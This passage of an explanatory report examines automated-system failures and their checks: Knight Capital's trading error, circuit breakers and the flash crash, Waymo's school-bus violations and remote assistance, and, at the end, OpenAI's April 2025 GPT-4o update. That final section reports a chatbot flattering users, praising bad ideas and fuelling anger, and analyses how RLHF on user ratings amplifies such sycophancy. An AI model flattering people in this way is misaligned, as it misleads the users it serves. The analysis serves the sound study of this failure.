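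A repair can also be too narrow. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. One of them did so ten months later.

### Limits that act before the order leaves

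When SMARS failed, Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block an order before it goes out if

- the order would take a customer or the firm over a credit or capital limit set in advance,
- its price or size is outside appropriate bounds, or
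- it appears to duplicate another order.

Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Pre-trade limits need no human reaction because people set them in advance and the broker's software checks each order against them before sending it.

A limit can only catch errors in what it measures. Knight had a rule that kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price on the market, but the rule didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, such as these 212. Even if it had, thousands of small orders near the market price could have passed it. The total was the clearest sign of trouble, but Knight had no automatic limit on it across the whole firm.

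Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and decided that they satisfied the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, lists among the order's lessons that brokers should have controls to halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

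### The flash crash and a five-second pause

Knight's fault was in one firm's software, whereas the crash of 6 May 2010 was produced by many firms' programs together, most of them doing what their owners intended. US share indexes were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* gives the results of a joint investigation by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets.

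At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. These resales raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

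The program corrected its selling pace every minute based on trading volume, which was the wrong measure. High volume usually means that a market can absorb a large sale, but some of the volume that afternoon came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

By 2:45 the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk to less than 1% of their value that morning. The price fell 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, as it does when a chain of automatic orders threatens to push the price past a set range. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling for about five more minutes.

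Slides the SEC (2010) presented that May also date the start of the rebound to the pause. The *Special Report* (2010) from FIA, the futures industry's trade association, adds that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than it had been that morning.

Five seconds was long enough for buyers, many of them probably programs, to place new orders before the next sale went through, though too short for people to find out why prices were falling. The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, because the price had been falling faster and faster until then. Still, a single event can't rule out that buyers would have returned at those prices anyway. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange and had an interest in praising its own mechanism, later urged regulators to require similar pauses in all share markets.

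The pause applied only to futures, and many individual stocks kept falling. Trading firms had set their own programs to halt after extreme price movements so that staff could check for errors. This was reasonable for each firm, but when many halted together, they removed the buyers that everyone else's orders relied on. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from recent values, which protected the investors involved only because the trades could still be reversed.

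The joint report came out nearly five months after the crash, and economists still argue over how much the fund's sale contributed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with helping to cause the crash by placing orders he didn't intend to have filled. The exchange's software had stopped the fall in futures without anyone first working out what caused it.

### How circuit breakers work now

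After the crash, US exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks. According to the SEC, they then proposed replacing these with Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which both blocks trades at extreme prices and pauses trading. The LULD Plan, which the exchanges run with the brokers' regulator FINRA, describes three stages.

1. **Price bands.** Data processors calculate a reference price, which is the average price of a stock's trades over the previous five minutes. They set a band above and below it, and exchanges may not trade outside the bands. For large companies' shares above $3, the bands are usually 5% away. With a reference price of $40, they are $38 and $42. For most smaller companies' shares above $3, they are 10% away.
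2. **Limit state.** If the lowest price that any seller is asking falls to $38, the stock enters a limit state. Buyers have 15 seconds to take all the shares on offer at that price, or sellers can cancel their orders. Trading then continues normally.
3. **Pause.** If some of those orders are still waiting after 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes. It can extend the pause by another five.

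The rules work the same way for a price that is rising too quickly. They apply only in regular trading hours, and for large companies the bands double in width during the last 25 minutes of the day.

Because the bands move with the price, they catch sudden changes but not gradual ones. A stock that lost 4% every five minutes would be down 22% after half an hour (0.96^6 ≈ 0.78) and might never reach its lower band. The market-wide breakers catch some of these gradual falls because they measure from the previous day's close. The fall on 6 May 2010 would have crossed the first threshold listed in Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020).

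Other exchanges pause trading differently. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-minute pause for share-index futures outside US trading hours. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) explains how South Korea's exchange halts trading in stages. Kim's *Buy-side circuit breaker activated on Kosdaq after sharp surge on Thursday* (2026) describes the use of a milder measure, the sidecar, on the Kosdaq, Korea's market for smaller companies. The sidecar holds back only program orders, which computers place automatically.

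| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US single-stock pause | Orders stuck at a price band for 15 seconds | Pauses one stock for 5 minutes |
| US market-wide breaker | Fall of 7% or 13% in a day | Halts all shares for 15 minutes, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| US market-wide breaker, last level | Fall of 20% in a day | Closes the market for the day |
| CME index futures, overnight | Move of more than 3.5% within an hour | Pauses trading for 2 minutes |
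| Kosdaq buying sidecar | Futures up 6% and index up 3%, for one minute | Holds program buy orders for 5 minutes |
| Korean breaker | Fall of 8% or 15% in a day | Halts trading for 20 minutes, then runs a 10-minute auction |
| Korean breaker, last level | Fall of 20% in a day | Closes the market for the day |

These rules all respond to prices, and none checks whether the orders behind a price were mistakes. A firm in Knight's position can still lose a great deal by repeatedly buying high and selling low inside the bands, so exchanges need other controls as well. FIA's *Best Practices for Exchange Volatility Control Mechanisms* (2023) lists limits on order size, throttles on the number of messages, and kill switches, which cut off a firm's orders.

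### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

Investors who expect a trading halt may rush to sell before it starts because they fear being unable to sell during it. Economists call this the magnet effect, since the threshold that triggers the halt seems to pull the price towards it. If the effect is strong, a circuit breaker hastens the price fall it is meant to manage.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modeled a market with and without a circuit breaker. As prices approached the threshold for a halt, they swung more widely, trading surged, and a halt became more likely. They report that real market data support these predictions. In their model, a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on why they are trading.

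In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it hit the second within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the system after four days of trading. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the discovery of proper prices. Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, investors had a strong reason to rush to sell after the first halt, so the case is stronger evidence against that design than against circuit breakers in general.

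*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that, by one measure, the magnet effect grew six-fold when the index came within three percentage points of a market-wide halt. This result comes from a small group of stocks that were rising to their upper price limits during a market collapse, so it doesn't directly measure a rush to sell.

Other researchers have found the opposite. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that trading calmed as prices neared their daily limits, though it also describes earlier findings as conflicting. A price limit on one stock differs from a market-wide halt because investors can still trade at the limit price and can sell something else if they need cash. Calm trading near a price limit therefore doesn't rule out a rush before a market-wide halt.

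*Critical Market Crashes* recounts the argument by defenders of circuit breakers that trading halts give brokers time to reach their clients and collect new instructions or money. It also notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses. Those losses show that circuit breakers don't reliably prevent crashes, but they don't show that the breakers made the losses worse.

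A better way to reduce the magnet effect is to design the breaker so that investors have less to fear. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* calculates that the effect is smaller when a halt is triggered by how violently prices are moving instead of by a fixed price. Investors can't race towards a threshold they can't see as a number on the screen. A short pause should help too, because being unable to sell for five seconds is much less alarming than having to wait until tomorrow. Pre-trade limits inside a firm need neither change. Other investors wouldn't have known that Knight was close to its own capital limit, so they couldn't have rushed to trade ahead of it.

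### Korea's halts in 2026

Most of the recent evidence comes from South Korea's exchange. A fall in its main share index, the KOSPI, triggered a market-wide halt on 7 July 2026, the sixth that year and the twelfth ever, according to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026). The year's total had reached eight by 29 July, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), compared with six halts in all earlier years combined.

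| Date in 2026 | Halt began | How far the KOSPI fell |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July | 1:51 p.m. | 8.19% at its lowest |
| 28 July | By 10:16 a.m. | 8.04% when trading halted |
| 29 July | 12:31 p.m. | More than 8% when trading halted |
| 15 October | Shortly after noon | 7.57% at the close |

The halts took effect as designed, but they didn't end the selling. On 7 July the exchange held back program sell orders for five minutes at 10:23 a.m., and the index still reached the 8% threshold three and a half hours later. On 28 July a halt gave investors 20 minutes to reconsider, and the next day another fall of more than 8% triggered another halt. Many investors were selling chip makers' shares because they doubted that technology companies' spending on AI would pay off, and more time to think doesn't necessarily remove such doubts.

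The index hardly fell any further after the halt on 7 July, which fits both sides of the argument. The pause may have calmed people, or the magnet effect may have sped up the fall to 8%, after which it lost momentum. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare how quickly the index fell from 7% to 8% with similar falls in markets that had no threshold there. MIT Sloan reports that Hui Chen raised a related doubt about the American halts of March 2020, asking whether exchanges needed to pause so often during a major economic shock.

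Korea's rules help with errors like Knight's. During a 20-minute halt, traders can cancel unfilled orders but can't place new ones, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026), which cites The Rio Times. A firm whose software has sent thousands of wrong orders can cancel the ones that haven't been filled. It is still left with the completed trades, and a halt in Seoul doesn't stop its software from trading abroad.

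## Waymo's school-bus violations and the fix that had to be checked

After repairing a faulty machine, its operator has to find out whether the repair worked. In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo changed the software that November. A year later, the road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the change had worked.

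Waymo corrects its cars through a slow loop, in which engineers change the whole fleet's software over several weeks, and a fast one, in which remote staff answer queries from individual cars within seconds. Both loops failed around Austin's school buses, for different reasons.

### Cameras on 519 buses

Texas drivers must stop, and stay stopped, when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. The school district in Austin installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. It now sees a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000, and human drivers commit nearly all of them. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some didn't stop at all.

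Waymo described the fault in a filing that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. In a software release dated 20 August, it changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software then sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road. The rule about priority vehicles was older and, by Waymo's account, had not caused this behaviour before. Knight Capital's Power Peg had also become dangerous when programmers changed a different part of the system.

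Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). They drove those miles with earlier software, so the record was little evidence of how the August release would behave near a bus.

### From the first violation to the recall query

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the August release across most of its fleet |
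| 22 September | First known violation that Waymo later traced to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a news report from Atlanta |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves a software fix |
| 5 November | Waymo begins installing the fix and writes to the Austin district about software updates |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes installing it |
| 20 November | Austin counts 19 violations, five of them since Waymo's letter |
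| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| Mid-January 2026 | Austin counts 24 violations |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006 |

The slow loop took 56 days from the first known violation to the last installation. Waymo spent 38 of those days noticing the pattern, finding the cause and approving a remedy, six validating the fix and 12 installing it. As at Tempe, working out what was happening took up most of the delay. Austin averaged 1.5 violations a week, so an eight-week delay means about 12 violations in that city alone.

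The recall was useful because it put the fault and the remedy on the public record, where others could compare them with what the cars did next. It did not change how the cars drove, because Waymo owns all of them and had already updated every one.

The people who saw the violations could not stop them. Austin ISD, the school district, demanded in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The letter described a recording of a car passing a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Four days later, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to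 fix illegal school bus passing* that Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed the fix was already sufficient.

A state regulator can order Waymo to stop, whereas the Austin district could only ask. In July 2026 Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered the company off the state's freeways on 17 November, after more encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

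### What the November fix left open

Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so some of the cars involved in the five violations between 5 and 20 November may have been running the old software. The violations don't prove that the fix failed, but they show that the district had good reason to doubt a letter's claim that updates were in place.

Later violations are harder to explain that way. Austin had issued its twentieth citation by 1 December and then released the videos (*Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*, Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2025). On 19 December, a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus (*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Blad, 2026).

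Waymo may have fixed one fault and left others. In its filing, Waymo ties 12 citations to the August release, but Austin had counted 19 violations by 20 November, and Atlanta's schools had reported six. Some of these violations may never have led to a citation, and others may have had a different cause. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) dates Atlanta's six cases back to May, so the August release can't have caused the earliest ones.

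In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed the test. Even if each car had encountered a bus every five minutes and responded correctly every time, Waymo would have had only 96 good results, too few to rule out a rare failure.

### What an absence of reports proves

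The arithmetic of the sprinkler's 30 dry mornings has a general form. Suppose that each encounter with a stopped bus goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* encounters in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record of that length would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

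*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Blad reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a local television station that the company's cars encounter school buses thousands of times every week across the United States. The last column below uses 3,000 encounters a week as the value for "thousands."

| Encounters without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Violations a week that the bound still allows |
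|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 300 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 |

A disastrous system could therefore still complete thirty encounters without a violation. Even 3,000 clean encounters, a full week for the whole fleet, would be consistent with three violations a week, twice the rate in Austin at the time. The bound is the highest rate that fits the record, and the true rate may be far lower.

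The rule also works for time. A period without failures is convincing evidence of a fix if the old rate would have produced about three. At Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week, that takes two weeks. Without a fix, a single week would still be free of violations 22% of the time (e^−1.5).

Austin's total rose from 19 to 24 violations between 20 November and mid-January, and school holidays may explain most of the apparent improvement. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, eight weeks would have produced 12 violations, and the chance of seeing five or fewer would have been only 2%, which would be strong evidence that the fix helped. But only weeks with school buses on the road should be counted. If Thanksgiving and Christmas took up three of the eight weeks, the old rate would have produced 7.5 violations, and the chance of seeing five or fewer would have been 24%.

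Missing cameras have the same effect. If only one bus in ten has a camera and nobody else reports violations, then only about 300 of 3,000 encounters with no reported violation were checked, and the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Austin can check every bus, but the safety engineer Philip Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Atlanta has depended on people witnessing violations. A month without reports is therefore weaker evidence of safe driving in Atlanta than in Austin.

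The assumption of independence is also optimistic. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, which may handle a bus straight ahead correctly every time but fail whenever a bus stands across a side street. Three thousand encounters of the first kind wouldn't show how it handles the second. In the Atlanta incident that prompted NHTSA's investigation, the car came out of a side street and drove around the front of the bus. When engineers install a new release, some earlier encounters no longer count because the cars were running a different version.

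### Better than human drivers?

Peña said that the updates completed by 17 November had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers", as KSAT reported in *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Koopman roughly calculated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. To settle this, someone would have to divide violations by encounters with stopped school buses for both groups. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus.

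Austin's cameras allow a cruder comparison without that number. They record about 3,500 illegal passes in half a school year, and Waymo's cars committed 24 in roughly that time, or one in every 146 passes. If Waymo's cars made up less than one in 146 of the vehicles that met stopped buses, they did worse than the average driver. Their share was probably smaller than that, since Waymo had only about 3,000 cars across six American cities. The five violations counted after 20 November give a similar result, though the sample is very small. Koopman's view looks closer to the truth for that autumn and early winter, at least in direction.

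Human drivers set a low standard. State school-transport officials estimate from surveys that Americans illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year. But a driver who does it in Austin doesn't change how anyone drives in Atlanta, whereas Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect. Because its vehicles drive the same way, Waymo can also correct the whole fleet in 12 days, provided the correction works.

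### No citations since March

The recall query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo's remedy date, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and investigate what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the query opened on a Friday, which was 6 November 2026.

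Most of the incidents came after the remedy, so Waymo did not simply find the fault, remove it and end the violations. The remedy may still have helped, because the faulty release had been in wide use for about two months, while the period since has lasted almost a year, and people report more incidents once an investigation makes the news.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". For Austin, this is much stronger evidence than anything available the previous winter. There were at least 20 school weeks between March and early November, and at the old rate Waymo's cars would have committed 30 violations in 20 weeks. With none in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old rate. This bound assumes that the cameras and police would have caught and cited every violation, and that Waymo's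 cars met school buses as often as before.

That proviso matters a lot in cities where some buses have no camera. The violation of 22 September 2025, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, never led to a citation. The reply also seems to be a concession that citations continued into the new year, months after the company had called the remedy complete. Something after the November fix may account for much of the improvement. NHTSA can find out by asking Waymo for its records of encounters with school buses, which don't depend on whether a bus had a camera.

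### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

On 12 January 2026, a car running the updated software correctly stopped for a school bus. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what happened next.

At about 7:55 a.m. the bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars passed the bus. The Waymo car then contacted remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere advises a driverless vehicle at its request. The prompt read "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

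The November fix addressed cars that drove on because they seemed to be in the bus's way. The January failure was different, because a person gave a car a false answer. Both failures look the same on the bus's camera, so investigators also needed the exchange between the car and the person in Michigan to trace the violation to its cause.

The answer also arrived in time, while the car was stopped. The loop failed because the answer was wrong, and in this case a slower reply would have been safer.

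Waymo stresses that its software can reject a remote worker's advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the January case casts doubt on this assurance. The criticism is fair, but the safeguard may have worked as designed. It checks suggestions against sensor data, so it can stop a car from following a suggested path into a cyclist. In the January case, the software had little basis for overruling the remote worker, because it had just asked her for the fact that determined whether the car was allowed to pass the bus.

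The NTSB has not determined why the worker answered "No". The senator's staff also ask whether she had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had left her with an outdated picture. Half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines and hold licences from there, but she was in Michigan. A lag of a fraction of a second is unlikely to explain her answer either, because the bus kept its stop arms out until after the car had passed.

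Her answer was what signal detection theory calls a miss. The opposite error is far less serious, since a car that waits needlessly behind a parked bus loses only a minute. Waymo could therefore require a second worker to confirm any "No" about a school bus. If each worker were independently wrong once in 100 answers, both would be wrong once in 10,000. The real gain would be smaller because both would see the same pictures. The extra answers would also require more staff.

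### How many cars one person can help

Markey asked seven companies in February 2026 how they use remote staff, and his office published their replies. Replying for Aurora, a driverless-truck company, Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a truck should stay safe even if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway.

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, replied that the company had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. A worker answers a car's request, usually within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for the next one. Workers don't watch particular cars. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a passenger has left, while others involve finding a path around an obstacle. McNamara said the cars resolve most requests themselves before a worker answers.

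How many cars can one person serve? Let a car run unaided for a time *U* between requests, and let each request take a time *S* to handle. The car then needs *S* minutes of attention in every *U* + *S* minutes. A person who is busy all the time can serve *N* cars when *N* × *S* = *U* + *S*, so

*N* = 1 + *U*/*S*.

Waymo's ratio is about 43 cars per worker. If a request takes 30 seconds, the formula gives 43 when each car asks for help once every 21 minutes. Waymo can handle more frequent requests because many of its cars are parked or charging at any given moment.

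The formula assumes that each request arrives just as the previous one ends, but real requests bunch together. In the standard model of one worker handling requests that arrive at random, the average wait is *S* × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of time the worker is busy. With 30-second requests, a car waits an average of 30 seconds if the worker is busy half the time, two minutes at 80% and nine and a half minutes at 95%. A pool of 70 workers has much shorter waits than 70 separate queues because any free worker can take the next request, but pooling helps only while the cars run into trouble at different times.

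All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their remote staff intervene. McNamara called the number a trade secret and argued that the raw count isn't material to how well the cars drive. He may be right about driving, but without *U*, nobody outside the company can calculate how many cars its staff could handle in an emergency.

The companies were more willing to discuss signal delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, and calls the connection "as fast as the blink of an eye". The senator's report treats the slower figure as a serious risk and cites research that 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, but acknowledges that no such limit is known for remote assistance. Both sides overemphasize signal delay. If a car waits ten seconds for an answer, the signal's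 round trip to the Philippines takes half a second of that. As with the Mars rovers, most of the loop delay comes from people and queues.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. These requests were a sensible precaution for the occasional broken light, but during the outage hundreds of cars reached dark signals at once.

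Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a "concentrated spike" in requests, followed by a backlog and delayed answers that added to congestion. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The formula shows how quickly 70 workers can fall behind. All the numbers below are invented except the 70 workers.

| | Time between requests | Time per request | Cars per worker | Cars for 70 workers |
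|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 21 minutes | 30 seconds | 43 | 3,010 |
| Blackout | 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 5 | 350 |
| Blackout with harder questions | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 | 140 |

If 700 cars request help at the same moment and all 70 workers are free, each worker has ten cars to handle. The last car waits about four and a half minutes if each request takes 30 seconds, and 18 minutes if each takes two minutes. Meanwhile it may be standing in a junction. Cars behind it have to find a way round, which can prompt more requests and lengthen the queue. Stanford CIS published a comment describing robotaxis that blocked one another. Someone has to free such cars in the right order, which remote staff may not see if they handle each car separately.

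During the San Francisco power outage, the city had to act as the observer. The power failed at about 1:09 p.m., according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). At 4 p.m. Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still carrying passengers. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., nearly five hours after the power failed. The later times come from the Chronicle's account, reprinted as Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

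GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, gives the fullest count of the harm. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line. If these second-hand figures are right, the cars made one long stop for every four or five dark signals they crossed.

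Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that mobile service failed too, so cars lost contact with their base, and that 63 of them reportedly stopped in intersections. Waymo's account mentions only the surge in requests, and its managers told the hearing that the system was overwhelmed. This matters for the remedy because extra staff can't help a car that has no connection. McNamara's letter says that a car without a connection can still drive on and find a place to pull over, which makes it harder to explain why the 63 cars stopped in intersections.

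Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophes, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Backup staff would help with a moderate surge, but in the table's worst case Waymo would need one worker for every two cars, ready at any hour, for an event that may happen once in several years. Companies can adjust the demand for remote help more cheaply. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and puts fewer cars on the road when they can't keep up.

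Waymo chose to have its cars request human checks less often. During the blackout it directed them to pull over, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began a fleet-wide update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, Smart Cities Dive reports. The change lengthens *U* when it matters most, but it removes a human check from thousands of crossings, so Waymo has to be confident beforehand that the cars handle dark signals well.

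Many cars can also get into trouble at once without a power cut. Waymo's cars were involved in gridlock again during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and Lurie asked California for statewide rules on robotaxis at major events and in emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

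## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and user ratings as a check

Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded what Waymo's cars did, while OpenAI relied more on users' opinions to check its chatbot, ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default AI model, after test users had responded well to the new version. The updated model praised bad ideas, validated people's doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

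Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* as a tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when that view conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. User ratings are a poor check on it because the people being flattered give the ratings.

### How ratings train a model

Developers turn people's opinions into training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

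1. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one, or rate single answers.
2. Engineers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these judgements. It gives every answer a score, called a reward.
3. They adjust the language model so that answers with high rewards become more likely.

The usual formula for the second step is the Bradley-Terry model. If *g* is the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B, the chance that a rater prefers A is

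*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−*g*).

If the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. Engineers know how often A wins (*P*) and need the gap between the rewards (*g*), so they invert the formula to get *g* = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a dull poem. One answer calls it wonderful, and the other correctly says that the second verse doesn't scan. If 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer, the reward gap *g* is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analyse multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(*βg*), where *β* is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. The table starts with a model that flatters 20% of the time.

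| Training pressure *β* | Flattering answers if 60% of raters prefer them | Flattering answers if 40% of raters prefer them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

If a modest majority of raters prefer flattery, training on their ratings can make the model flatter users almost every time. The same training almost eliminates flattery if most raters prefer accuracy.

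Collecting more ratings doesn't help. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of choosing the flattering answer, the majority will choose it about 98% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that paid raters often work under the same conditions, which can bias them all in the same direction, so a quality check that looks for disagreement between raters won't remove the bias.

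Strong preferences count for more than mild ones. Suppose a flattering answer wins 60% of the votes against each of nine accurate answers, but only 1% against a tenth that is exceptionally good. The flattering answer wins 54% of all the votes, but the accurate answers have a higher average reward. This is because the formula turns a 99-to-1 defeat into a very large gap in reward.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated and scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several new answers and kept the one with the highest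 reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

Earlier results were also mixed, showing that RLHF can increase sycophancy but doesn't always do so. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 sometimes preferred sycophantic answers to truthful ones, though optimising answers to score well on it reduced some kinds of sycophancy. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) found that a public reward model had only a slight effect on how much a chatbot flattered people about poems.

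Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the risk is greatest when people rate answers to their own questions, since someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are rating answers to their own questions.

### What went into the update

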